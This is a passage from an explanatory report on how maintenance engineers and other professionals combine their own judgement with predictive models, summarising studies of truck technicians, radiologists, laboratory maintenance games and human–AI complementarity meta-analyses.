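Experts can also change a model without writing rules, if the developer retrains it on their corrections. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for used gas-turbine parts such as blades. Engineers normally look up defects in a repair manual and judge unusual ones case by case. New lessons are added to the manual only every one or two years. The system learns from past decisions on unusual defects and suggests whether to use a part as it is, rework it or scrap it. An engineer who disagrees enters a correction, which the system stores and uses to update the model.

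The system makes cautious suggestions by choosing the most serious option with a probability above 30%. For example, if the model gives a 40% probability to "use as is", 22% to "rework" and 38% to "scrap", the system suggests scrapping the part. On data from a large gas-turbine company, this rule reduced the share of suggestions that were too optimistic from 8.0% to 5.0%, and the F1 score fell by only half a point, to 88.5%. Engineers should know that the suggestions are already cautious, since otherwise they may add their own caution.

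Zhu and colleagues do not measure whether corrections made the suggestions better. The model learns what engineers decided, so its score reflects agreement with them, and nobody finds out whether a scrapped blade would have lasted. The model can also learn something false from corrections based on information it doesn't have. Suppose the pump engineer overrides the model on five pumps because of a grinding noise, and all five happen to have oil at 65 °C. If the noise isn't an input, a model retrained on her decisions may learn to treat 65 °C as dangerous. If she gave her reason with each correction, the developer could add the noise to the data, or at least keep those five cases out of the training set.

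### Dividing the cases

A plant can also have the engineer inspect only some machines and rely on the model's predictions for the rest. The simplest way to choose which ones she inspects is to use likelihood ratios. Suppose her findings at a pump seldom have a ratio above 4 or below ¼, and the break-even risk is 30%. She can then concentrate on pumps with a predicted risk between about 10% and 63%, because outside that range her findings will seldom change the decision. If a pump has a predicted risk of 2%, for example, even a ratio of 4 raises the risk to only 7.5%.

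This method works only if the predictions are well calibrated and the data are sound. Pumps with a failed sensor or readings outside the training range should go to the engineer regardless of the model's prediction. Operators also need a way to call her about a pump that isn't on her list, because some signs of failure, such as oil pouring across the floor, have a ratio far above 4.

To route by expected error, the plant groups similar cases, uses past results to estimate the model's and the engineer's typical errors in each group, and sends each group to whichever has the smaller error, allowing for the cost of the engineer's time. On a familiar type of pump, the model might typically be off by 10 days and the engineer by 20, while on a newly installed type the engineer might be more accurate. But sending a case to only one of them wastes the other's evidence. For the pump about to move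 to lighter duty, the model alone gives 60 days and the engineer alone gives 50, while the best estimate using both is 80. Routing to the engineer therefore works better if she sees the model's prediction and adjusts it.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use human judgement to separate cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. Whether an expert can do this within a group of cases is a better criterion for routing that group to the expert than overall accuracy. An engineer may be less accurate than the model across the whole fleet and still be able to pick out which of forty pumps with nearly identical readings will fail, so those forty are worth her attention. If she can't do the same within another group, the plant can leave that group to the model.

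With selective advice, the person judges every case, and the software selects the cases in which to show its prediction. Noti and Chen trained such software to identify when an algorithm's estimate of pretrial risk was likely to be more accurate than a person's. The training data were 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, in cases where the outcome was known. They then tested the software with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. It showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases.

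| | Never shown | Always shown after a first estimate | Shown selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| Accuracy with large errors penalised more | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Advice followed exactly | – | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| False alarms among low-risk defendants | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| Violations missed | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80 on the two accuracy measures, so people with selective advice did better on one and worse on the other. Showing the estimate in a random selection of cases gave scores of 0.578 and 0.755, no better than always showing it, so the choice of cases mattered. People also followed the algorithm more closely when they saw it less often. Noti and Chen suspect that constant advice becomes routine and people stop attending to it.

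The last two rows matter more for maintenance than the accuracy scores. Selective advice cut false alarms but raised the share of missed violations from 42% to 51%. Suppose the same rates applied to pumps, a third of which were going to fail. If each needless repair cost 3,000 and each missed failure 7,000, the errors would cost about 1,660 per pump with selective advice and 1,740 with constant advice. If a missed failure cost 20,000, selective advice would cost more, at about 3,370 per pump compared with 3,130, unless engineers responded to the higher cost by repairing pumps with a lower risk of failure.

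The participants were laypeople who knew little about the defendants that the algorithm didn't, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about engineers who know things the model doesn't. An engineer who can combine a likelihood ratio with the model's odds needs the model's figure every time. Hiding the figure makes sense mainly when people combine it badly with their own evidence. Even then, a plant would have trouble explaining after an accident why its software had hidden a risk estimate, so the engineer should be able to see it on request.

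*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) studies a similar choice for recommendations. Online participants each made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task, with help from one of several algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that recommendations change people's decisions only where those people are uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than people without help or any of the algorithms alone. McLaughlin and Spiess recommend that designers who have records only of unassisted decisions learn from the mistakes in those decisions. For example, if technicians reliably notice leaking seals but miss slow rises in vibration, the software should concentrate on vibration.

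### Matching the procedure to the plant

A plant can use several of these procedures together. With 200 pumps, it might let the model decide for those with a predicted failure probability below 10%, ask the engineer to adjust the prediction for the others, and add an input or a rule for any fact she mentions repeatedly. Nobody appears to have compared all five procedures in one experiment, and only the research on rules and corrections was done in maintenance. The matches below therefore rest partly on judgement.

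| Procedure | Time available | Number of machines | How often private information matters | Recorded past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the prediction | A minute or two per machine | A few dozen at most | Now and then, with different facts each time | Not needed, though a file of similar cases helps |
| Judge first, then see the prediction | Enough for a full examination | A few expensive ones | Often | Not needed to start |
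| State only the adjustment | A few minutes, or seconds when there is nothing to add | Dozens to a few hundred | Often or seldom, if the engineer knows the model's inputs | Needed only to scale the adjustments |
| Write rules or retrain on corrections | Hours of preparation, then little per machine | Hundreds or thousands | The same facts recur and staff record them | Needed to set the weights and test the result |
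| Divide the cases | None for most machines | Hundreds or thousands | Mainly in groups that the plant can identify | Needed for learned routing and selective advice, and to check calibration for a simple risk band |

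## What maintenance staff have done with predictions and advice

Most of the experiments on combining predictions with human judgement used students, online workers or members of other professions, so there is less evidence about maintenance staff. The most detailed study of maintenance staff follows truck technicians in the US before and after their employer bought a tool that predicts breakdowns.

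### A truck fleet with a new prediction tool

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studies engine repairs at a company that makes consumer goods and delivers them in its own heavy-duty trucks. Several hundred technicians decide on the repairs, and each typically looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes a day, so a technician with 30 trucks receives about 120,000 readings a day. A fault code is a message that the truck's computer generates when a reading breaks a factory-set rule. The codes are of limited help in finding the readings that matter because, according to the technicians, a great many are false alarms.

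In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It issues an alert when it predicts a high risk of a fault such as engine overheating or a coolant leak, and managers labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity. The tool calculates its alerts entirely from sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see, so an alert puts this shared information in a more convenient form.

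The tool does not account for costs, so technicians still had to weigh parts, labour and workshop space against the consequences of a breakdown, which include towing, a hired replacement truck, late deliveries and inconvenience to drivers the company wants to keep.

The data cover September 2019 to March 2020, before the tool was introduced, and March 2021 to November 2022, starting a year after. They include about 700 trucks, 1.3 billion sensor readings and nearly 3,000 alerts. Harris and Yellen counted only repairs that technicians chose to make, not scheduled maintenance.

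### How technicians responded to the alerts

A high-severity alert preceded 21.4% of breakdowns but appeared in only 2.3% of the weeks in which a truck didn't break down, a likelihood ratio of about 9. Since about 1.7% of trucks broke down in any week, a truck with an alert had about a 14% chance of breaking down. Without repairs, that chance would be higher, because technicians repaired some of these trucks before they could fail.

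To measure how much the alerts changed behaviour, Harris and Yellen had to account for repairs that the same readings would have prompted anyway. They trained a model to reproduce the tool's alerts and ran it on data from before March 2020 to identify weeks when the tool would have issued one. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before. Once technicians had the tool, the increase in weeks with an alert was 26.3 points. The difference of 18.0 points is the estimated effect of the alert, which is large for a fleet where technicians repair about 10.5% of trucks in an ordinary week. Medium-severity alerts, which were much poorer predictors, had an effect of only 5.2 points.

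Technicians repaired only 36.6% of trucks in the week of a high-severity alert, but many of the others may not have been worth repairing that week. Harris and Yellen estimate that the break-even risk, above which a repair is worthwhile, averaged 11.5% in this period and varied widely. For example, a truck with a 14% risk of failure should be repaired at a quiet workshop with the part in stock, where the break-even risk might be 8%, but should wait at a workshop with a long queue and no part, where it might be 20%. A manager who judged technicians by the share of alerts they acted on would penalise some correct decisions to wait.

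The fleet's overall results did not visibly improve. Each week, technicians repaired 10.8% of trucks before the tool was introduced and 10.5% afterwards, while the weekly breakdown rate rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant.

However, the pandemic began between the two periods. The average repair cost $128 (about 21%) more in the later period, and workshops had about 12% more open jobs per truck. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of more expensive repairs.

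### Separating beliefs from costs

When a technician leaves a truck alone, she may think it is healthy, or she may find the repair too expensive this week. Harris and Yellen separate these reasons with a structural model, a set of equations for how technicians decide, which they fit to the decisions technicians made. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model assumes that a technician repairs a truck when the risk she perceives is above the break-even risk.
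2. It compares trucks with the same readings at busy and quiet workshops. A queue in the workshop doesn't make an engine more likely to fail, so any difference in repairs reflects costs.
3. It compares trucks with different readings at equally busy workshops. Past bills show how far the readings affect the price of a repair, and the rest of the difference reflects perceived risk.
4. These comparisons show which trucks technicians consider riskier, but not the percentages they have in mind. To get percentages, the model assumes that their average perceived risk equals the actual breakdown rate, and that they see no risk at all in the safest case.
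5. It allows for the future, because a repair this week also makes a repair next week less likely to be necessary.

Harris and Yellen estimated the technicians' beliefs separately for the periods before and after the tool, then compared those estimates with the breakdowns that followed. This is a real check because they had not used breakdown records to estimate the beliefs, apart from the overall breakdown rate. They could check only weeks without a repair, since they couldn't tell whether a repaired truck would otherwise have failed.

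Harris and Yellen measure technicians' predictive ability by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a technician rated a randomly chosen truck that broke down in a given week as riskier than a randomly chosen truck that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect foresight gives 1. Technicians' AUC rose from 0.598 without the tool to 0.704 with it, so they would rank about 70 of 100 such pairs correctly instead of 60. A machine-learning model that Harris and Yellen trained on the same truck data reached 0.779, which suggests that the tool closed more than half of the gap between the technicians and the best available prediction.

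The technicians' earlier errors were largely random. They gave very different ratings to trucks with similar true risks, rather than consistently rating trucks as too risky or too safe. With the tool, the model's measure of this random error fell from 2.40 to 0.28. Professional technicians can evidently read sensors erratically, which strengthens the case for asking them only to adjust for their private information.

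### What the tool was worth

To estimate the value of better predictions, Harris and Yellen used pre-pandemic repair costs to simulate 500,000 truck-years for each of three kinds of technician: one without the tool, one with it, and one who knew the best available risk estimate for every truck. With a breakdown cost of $5,000, the tool saved $240 per truck a year, and the best estimate would have saved another $43, so the tool delivered 85% of the feasible saving. The company considered a breakdown cost of up to $10,000 reasonable, and at $10,000 the tool would save $480 per truck a year. For 700 trucks, it would save $168,000 to $336,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool.

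Managers had bought the tool to catch breakdowns, but in the simulation it saved money only on repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck a year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Technicians made the wrong decision in 4.3% of truck-weeks without the tool and 1.5% with it. Without the tool, they sometimes overestimated the risk by ten percentage points or more and made expensive repairs that the truck didn't need.

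Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of an alert reassured technicians about such trucks. Taken alone, the absence of a high-severity alert is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which lowers a 1.7% risk only to 1.4%. It could still help a technician who would otherwise have put the risk at 15%. They also mention that a technician who used to repair trucks for fear of blame may feel safer leaving one alone when the tool has issued no alert, because she has an excuse if it breaks down. This could look like better judgement in the model, since her repairs follow the alerts more closely in both cases.

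### How far the result depends on the model

The estimated improvement in ranking trucks is valid only if steps 2 and 3 separate costs from beliefs correctly and technicians have no private information about breakdowns. The estimated dollar saving also requires that technicians know the costs, that their beliefs are right on average, that a repair resets the engine's condition, and that the simulation correctly describes how risk changes from week to week.

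The assumption about private information is reasonable for a truck with hundreds of sensors, but it excludes the kind of fact that matters for the pump. Suppose a technician repairs a truck because the driver reported a rattle. If rattles are unrelated to the sensor readings, the repair is modelled as the result of an unusually low cost. If rattles tend to come with certain readings, it is modelled as skill in interpreting those readings. The study therefore can't show how much private information the technicians had. The 85% is a share of what recorded data could save, so a technician who also used the driver's report might do better than the simulated best.

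Some of the saving wouldn't appear in the company's accounts, because the simulated repair costs include problems such as a missing part or a crowded workshop. The repair rate in the raw figures also hardly changed, although fewer needless repairs and higher repair costs should both have lowered it. Harris and Yellen say the trucks may also have become more likely to break down, and they estimate that unexplained costs varied about 42% more after the pandemic began. It's hard to test these explanations without a comparable fleet that didn't have the tool, or to rule out that the technicians gained experience.

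The study dates from January 2024. A July 2025 CV (Harris, 2025) still lists it as a working paper under a slightly different title, so a journal may not have peer-reviewed it.

With those reservations, the fleet is good evidence that a tool can help professionals without giving them new information. The gain came from better interpretation of information that the tool and the technicians both had, and the technicians still supplied the costs. A plant whose technicians already read a few sensors well should expect a smaller gain than a fleet whose technicians face 120,000 readings a day.

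### Whether staff accept the advice

The truck technicians used their tool at least some of the time, but staff elsewhere often refuse to. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands have studied why. In *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on how new systems change people's work and drew up ten propositions about how people make decisions with predictive maintenance. They then interviewed six experts from universities and industry to check that each proposition was relevant. The review and interviews led them to four factors that help people adopt such a system:

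- trust between the decision-maker and the model, and also between the decision-maker and the people who made it
- control over the decision
- enough cognitive resources, meaning the attention and mental effort that the decision requires
- a sensible allocation of decisions within the organisation

The engineer may trust the 20% failure prediction for the pump more if she can ask the model's developer how he handled past repairs. She keeps some control if she can adjust the prediction for the grinding noise. It also matters who is assigned the decision, because a planner may know next week's production schedule while a technician knows about the noise, and whoever decides needs both facts.

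Six experts can confirm that these factors matter in practice, but they can't establish how much each one would increase the use of predictions. In *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, van Oudenhoven describes two kinds of follow-up study. One involves interviewing staff at a private company, where only planners plan maintenance, and at a public one, where technicians can plan it too. The interviewer asks how they use their current software, how they would respond to a more advanced predictive system, and what leads them to accept or reject its advice. The answers should help explain why staff reject advice, although people can't always predict how they will respond to a system they haven't used.

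The other kind is a series of experiments, first online and then, if possible, with companies. They vary how much control people have and how the software words its advice, and measure acceptance and the quality of decisions. The outline describes these designs but reports no results. The university awarded a doctorate for the resulting thesis, *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance*, in April 2025.

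Measuring both acceptance and decision quality is important because acceptance can rise while decisions get worse. An engineer who finds metal flakes in the oil but keeps to the model's 20% failure prediction has accepted its advice completely and made a worse decision. If the software gave her more control, she might depart from the prediction more often and decide better.

A plant can investigate the reasons for refusal itself, using a framework from PrimaVera, the Dutch research consortium behind this work. The framework applies to any decision process that involves maintenance employees. It requires only staff time, but employees need some autonomy for it to be useful. It records people's subjective experience and can't assess the quality of the technology, so it may show why technicians ignore a failure model but not whether they are right to do so.

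### Acting too early or too late on a known risk

A technician who accepts a prediction still has to decide when the risk is high enough to act. Tan and Basten tested how people make this decision in *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, which they believe is the first laboratory study of maintenance decisions. They recruited 180 students at a Chinese university to look after an imaginary machine for 20 rounds, with real money at stake.

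The machine earned 1 unit of money in every stage of a round. The player saw the machine's exact failure risk, which rose by a random amount from stage to stage, and either waited or paid 1 for preventive action. Preventive action ended the round. If the player waited, the machine could fail, which also ended the round and cost 4, 6 or 10, depending on the player's group.

This resembles the choice between replacing a part now and replacing it at the next opportunity. With *p*, *F* and *R* as in the break-even formula, and *b* for what the machine earns in a stage, a player who wants the highest average payoff should act when

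*p* × (*F* − *R*) > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The left side is the expected extra cost of a failure, and the right side is what the player can expect to earn by running the machine for one more stage. With *R* and *b* both equal to 1, the best threshold is 1 / *F*, or 25%, 17% and 10% for the three sizes of loss. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the risk rises, because a player whose machine survives can decide again at the next stage.

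| Cost of a failure | Largest rise in risk per stage | Best threshold | Players' average threshold | Failures with the best threshold | Players' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10% | 15% | 18% | 40% |
| 6 | 5 points | 17% | 16% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 5 points | 25% | 17% | 72% | 54% |
| 4 | 10 points | 25% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 15 points | 25% | 27% | 35% | 53% |

Among the groups whose risk rose slowly, players acted too late when a failure cost 10 and too early when it cost 4. The thresholds at which they acted differed by only 2 points between those groups, when they should have differed by 15. Acting too late reduced earnings by 35% compared with using the best threshold, while acting too early reduced them by 9%.

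The thresholds come only from rounds that ended in preventive action, so they leave out machines that failed while a patient player was waiting. The failure rates include every round and support the same conclusion.

Players also reacted to how fast the risk rose, although they should have ignored this. They let the risk reach 27% before acting when it rose quickly, and 17% when it rose slowly. Tan and Basten attribute this partly to the number of decisions a player had already made in the round. The risk players would tolerate fell over the first four to six stages, then rose again.

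In a further test with 49 people, the failure risk stayed at 10% throughout, and the loss from a failure was 4 or 6. The best policy was never to take preventive action. Players still took it in 24% of rounds when the loss was 4, most often at the eighth stage, and in 33% when the loss was 6, most often at the sixth. The machine had not changed by then, but players had already waited several times and perhaps felt that their luck would run out.

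Tan and Basten compared how well several psychological explanations fitted the players' decisions. The best single explanation was anticipated regret, where people choose partly to avoid wishing later that they had chosen differently. A player can regret stopping a machine that might have kept earning, or regret waiting if it then fails. The fit improved when Tan and Basten added a stronger dislike of losses and a distorted view of probabilities. This suggests that better arithmetic alone might not change players' behaviour, although a good fit doesn't prove that they felt regret.

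Practice didn't reliably help either. Over the 20 rounds, players became more inclined to act, regardless of the loss from a failure. That moved them towards the best threshold when the loss was 10 and away from it when the loss was 4. The same pattern appeared among 150 people who knew exactly how much the risk would rise next, so uncertainty about the rise doesn't explain it. Lowering the loss from 10 to 4 moved the best time to act from stage 4 to stage 10, but moved the most common choice only from stage 6 to stage 7.

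The experts were 39 researchers and practitioners in condition-based maintenance, who played the game unpaid on their phones at a workshop. Their decisions also differed significantly with how fast the risk rose, but not with the size of the loss. Each group had only seven or eight people, so the test could easily have missed a small response to the loss. But it detected the effect of speed with groups of that size, so it would probably have detected a 15-point change in the threshold too. Their expertise apparently didn't make them respond to the loss as strongly as they should have, at least in an unpaid game.

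The truck fleet's managers told Harris and Yellen that neither they nor the technicians considered differences in breakdown costs between trucks. The structural model therefore uses the same breakdown cost for every truck, and its estimate of the saving depends on that cost being correct. If a breakdown with an urgent delivery on board costs much more than one with an empty trailer, technicians could save more from the same predictions by acting at a lower predicted risk when the load is urgent.

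If an urgent order halved the pump's break-even risk to 15%, an engineer who responded as weakly as the students would lower her threshold only from 30% to about 28%. She would leave a pump with a 20% risk running, at an average cost of 4,000, instead of repairing it for 3,000.

Tan and Basten recommend that managers set software to ask for decisions at a moderate frequency, because frequent prompts may lead to needless early repairs and infrequent ones to late repairs. But none of their experiments varied the frequency of prompts for the same machine, so a plant should test a moderate frequency before relying on it. The plant could also have the software calculate the break-even risk from current costs and show it next to the prediction. The players saw the risk at every stage but had to work out how much risk was too much.

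## When a person and a model together do better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. A pair can easily improve on the person without meeting this standard. The truck technicians made better decisions after their employer bought the prediction tool, but a machine-learning model ranked the trucks by risk more accurately than the technicians did even with the tool. An automatic rule might therefore have saved more, so the technicians' improvement doesn't show that the company was right to combine the tool with their judgement.

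### Three comparisons

Suppose a plant has 100 pumps, 20 of which will fail within the month unless somebody repairs them. A planned repair costs 3,000 and a failure 10,000, as before. The plant compares three ways of choosing which pumps to repair:

| Who decides | Pumps repaired | Failing pumps among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 30 | 10 | 190,000 |
| Model alone | 25 | 14 | 135,000 |
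| Engineer with the model | 28 | 13 | 154,000 |

Giving the engineer the model's predictions saves the plant 36,000, but repairing whatever the model flags, without consulting her, would save another 19,000. A comparison of her results before and after she got the predictions would show only the first saving. The engineer and the model together do better than the engineer alone but worse than the model alone, so there is no complementarity.

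The right comparison depends on which arrangements the plant can choose. If safety rules require an engineer to decide, managers only need to know whether she decides better with the model than without it. If software already schedules the repairs, they need to know whether adding an engineer's review improves on the model alone. If the plant can choose any arrangement, they should compare the engineer and model together with whichever does better alone.

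The result can also depend on the measure. Suppose the engineer with the model had repaired 35 pumps, including 18 of the 20 failing ones. She would have made 19 mistakes, two more than the model alone, but the total cost would have been 125,000, which is 10,000 less, because a missed failure costs more than a needless repair. A study that counted only mistakes would have favoured the model alone, even though it was more expensive.

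Luck also affects the totals. If she had repaired two of the failing pumps she missed instead of making two of the needless repairs in the table, her total would have been 134,000, just below the model's. A trial on 100 pumps is therefore too small to show which approach is better unless the difference is large.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Those 74, from January 2020 to June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

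Hedges' *g* puts different kinds of score on one scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By this measure, a person and a model working together did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, a small effect.

Results varied widely around these averages. When people chose between fixed options, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better by 0.19, although that figure is based on few results and the true effect could be zero. Which of the two was better alone made more difference. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54.

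One research team's experiments used the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own judgement, but they didn't test this explanation.

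This is discouraging for a plant with a good failure model, because deciding whether to repair a pump is a choice between fixed options. However, the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues compared did not include whether the person knew something the AI didn't. An engineer who has heard a grinding noise is better able to improve on the AI's judgement than somebody reading the same hotel review as the AI.

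The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The other results, more than nine in ten, couldn't show whether there was complementarity.

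Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had too few experiments to establish this. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data are probably wrong. This analysis excludes simple predictive models, which makes it more relevant to a maintenance assistant built on a language model than to the pump's failure model.

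### An experiment with radiologists

The radiologists mentioned earlier had both a good model and private information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories, so the history was private information, like the grinding noise.

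Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could see how the AI's figure changed an individual radiologist's estimate for a given patient. In one group, the two judgements were at least two weeks apart. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so they measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five senior chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their errors by 4%. On the AUC scale used for the truck technicians, the AI scored 0.85, and a good statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88. Combining the two could therefore do better than either alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this when they used the AI's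 predictions themselves.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened it when the AI gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and worsened the performance of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

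Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, in effect raising its likelihood ratio to the power 0.26, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only 1.4. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight is fairly harmless by itself, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap between the engineer's evidence and the model's can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the engineer reads the pump's sensors and puts the risk of failure at 40%, while the model makes more accurate use of the same readings and gives 20%. She has no private information, so she should accept the 20%. But only 10% of such pumps fail in an ordinary month, so if she treats the model's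 figure as separate evidence of failure, she multiplies her odds by 2.25 and raises her estimate to 60%. If she also gives it as little weight as the radiologists did, she raises her estimate only to about 45%, which is still further from 20% than her original 40%.

The radiologists made the same mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how someone who ignored the overlap would respond to the prediction. Errors in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average error across the experiment was 0.22.

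| Response of somebody who ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' instructions explained that the AI used only the X-ray, and included 50 example predictions and a test of their understanding. The radiologists still double-counted the evidence that both they and the AI had seen. There was no comparison group without this information, so it may have helped somewhat, as feature transparency did in demand forecasting. But a plant shouldn't assume that a statement listing the model's inputs will be enough to prevent double-counting.

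### The case for assigning each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI. For each level of the AI's prediction, they calculated which of these three options had the lowest total cost, counting both mistakes and the radiologist's time, which they valued at $10 a patient.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is very expensive, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI's predicted probability of cloudy areas was very low, the AI alone did better than radiologists who had seen its prediction. When the prediction was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better. The assignment with the fewest costly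 mistakes would also save about $4.90 of working time per patient compared with having radiologists read every case.

The argument is weaker for pumps. A radiologist who doesn't see the prediction still sees the X-ray, which contains most of the same evidence, but an engineer without the failure model's prediction has to interpret the sensor readings herself. The truck technicians did this erratically. And if the plant leaves a pump to the model, nobody takes the grinding noise into account.

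Separate assignment is therefore easiest to justify when the person and the AI examine the same evidence. Even then, a better display may be an alternative, since the Siemens inspectors who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues also limit their recommendation to people who continue to make these mistakes. They calculate that radiologists who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement should see the prediction in many more cases. They did not study software that combines a person's estimate with the AI's, because people might change what they report once they know how the software will use it. A plant that asks the engineer only for an adjustment based on her private information would have to watch for this too.

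### Added information and the errors in using it

The radiologists' result suggests a general way to predict whether a pair will do well. Amin and colleagues split the effect of showing somebody a prediction into two parts:

benefit = value of the information the model adds − loss from combining it badly.

The value of the added information is how much the prediction would reduce the error of a user who made perfect use of it. This value can be small even for an excellent model if the user already has the same evidence. The loss is how much more error the actual user makes than the perfect one. When the loss is larger than the value, the person decides better without the prediction.

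To calculate both parts, Amin and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Write *h* for the precision of the engineer's evidence, *m* for the model's, *k* for what everybody knows about such pumps, and λ again for the share of the model's evidence that the engineer already has. Her average squared error is 1 / (*k* + *h*) alone, and the model's is 1 / (*k* + *m*). If she uses the prediction but ignores the overlap, her error is

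1 / *T* + 2λ*m* / *T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *m*.

If *k*, *h* and *m* are all 1, she and the model each have an error of 0.50 alone. If they share half of the model's evidence, a perfect combination would reduce the error to 0.43. Ignoring the overlap would give 0.44, which is still lower than either alone. If they share 80% of the model's evidence, a perfect combination would give 0.47, but ignoring the overlap would give 0.51, slightly worse than either alone.

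The same formulas show how strong the model can be before the plant does better relying on it alone. The figures below again assume that general knowledge is worth as much as the engineer's evidence.

| Share of the model's evidence that she already has | Strength of the model's evidence, relative to hers, at which the pair does best |
|---|---|
| 25% | Up to 2.6 times |
| 50% | Up to 1.4 times |
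| 67% | Between 0.7 and 1.1 times |
| 75% or more | None |

So two plants with equally good models can need different arrangements. An engineer who mostly knows about noises, repairs and production plans can usefully work with a model that predicts failures considerably better than she does. But if she mostly relies on the same readings the model uses, it may be better not to combine her judgement with a model of any quality, unless she learns to allow for the overlap.

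Amin and colleagues also argue that a better algorithm won't reduce the overlap if it uses the same sources of data, because it picks up evidence that people already have and evidence that they lack in roughly constant proportions. They suggest training models to predict what people miss. For the pump, this could mean focusing on slow changes in vibration that engineers tend to overlook. Adding a microphone that records the grinding noise increases the overlap, but adding a sensor for something that nobody in the plant can observe reduces it.

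They haven't tested the framework on data, and it simplifies people's behaviour. The user in their calculations ignores the overlap completely but otherwise weighs the evidence correctly, whereas the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. The thresholds are therefore too uncertain to apply to a particular pump, but the conclusion that overlap matters as much as accuracy is more robust.

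### Whether people should overrule a good model

Amin and colleagues' results support the strong position that people should leave a good model alone. In their framework, a model that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a user who ignores the overlap and never learns. The 2024 meta-analysis also supports this position, since pairs lost the most performance where the AI was better than the person.

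The argument against removing people is that it discards what only they know. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) notes that most firms still let managers override their software because managers may have private information. People can also stop absurd mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases probably won't include such an error, so it will understate the value of having somebody watch.

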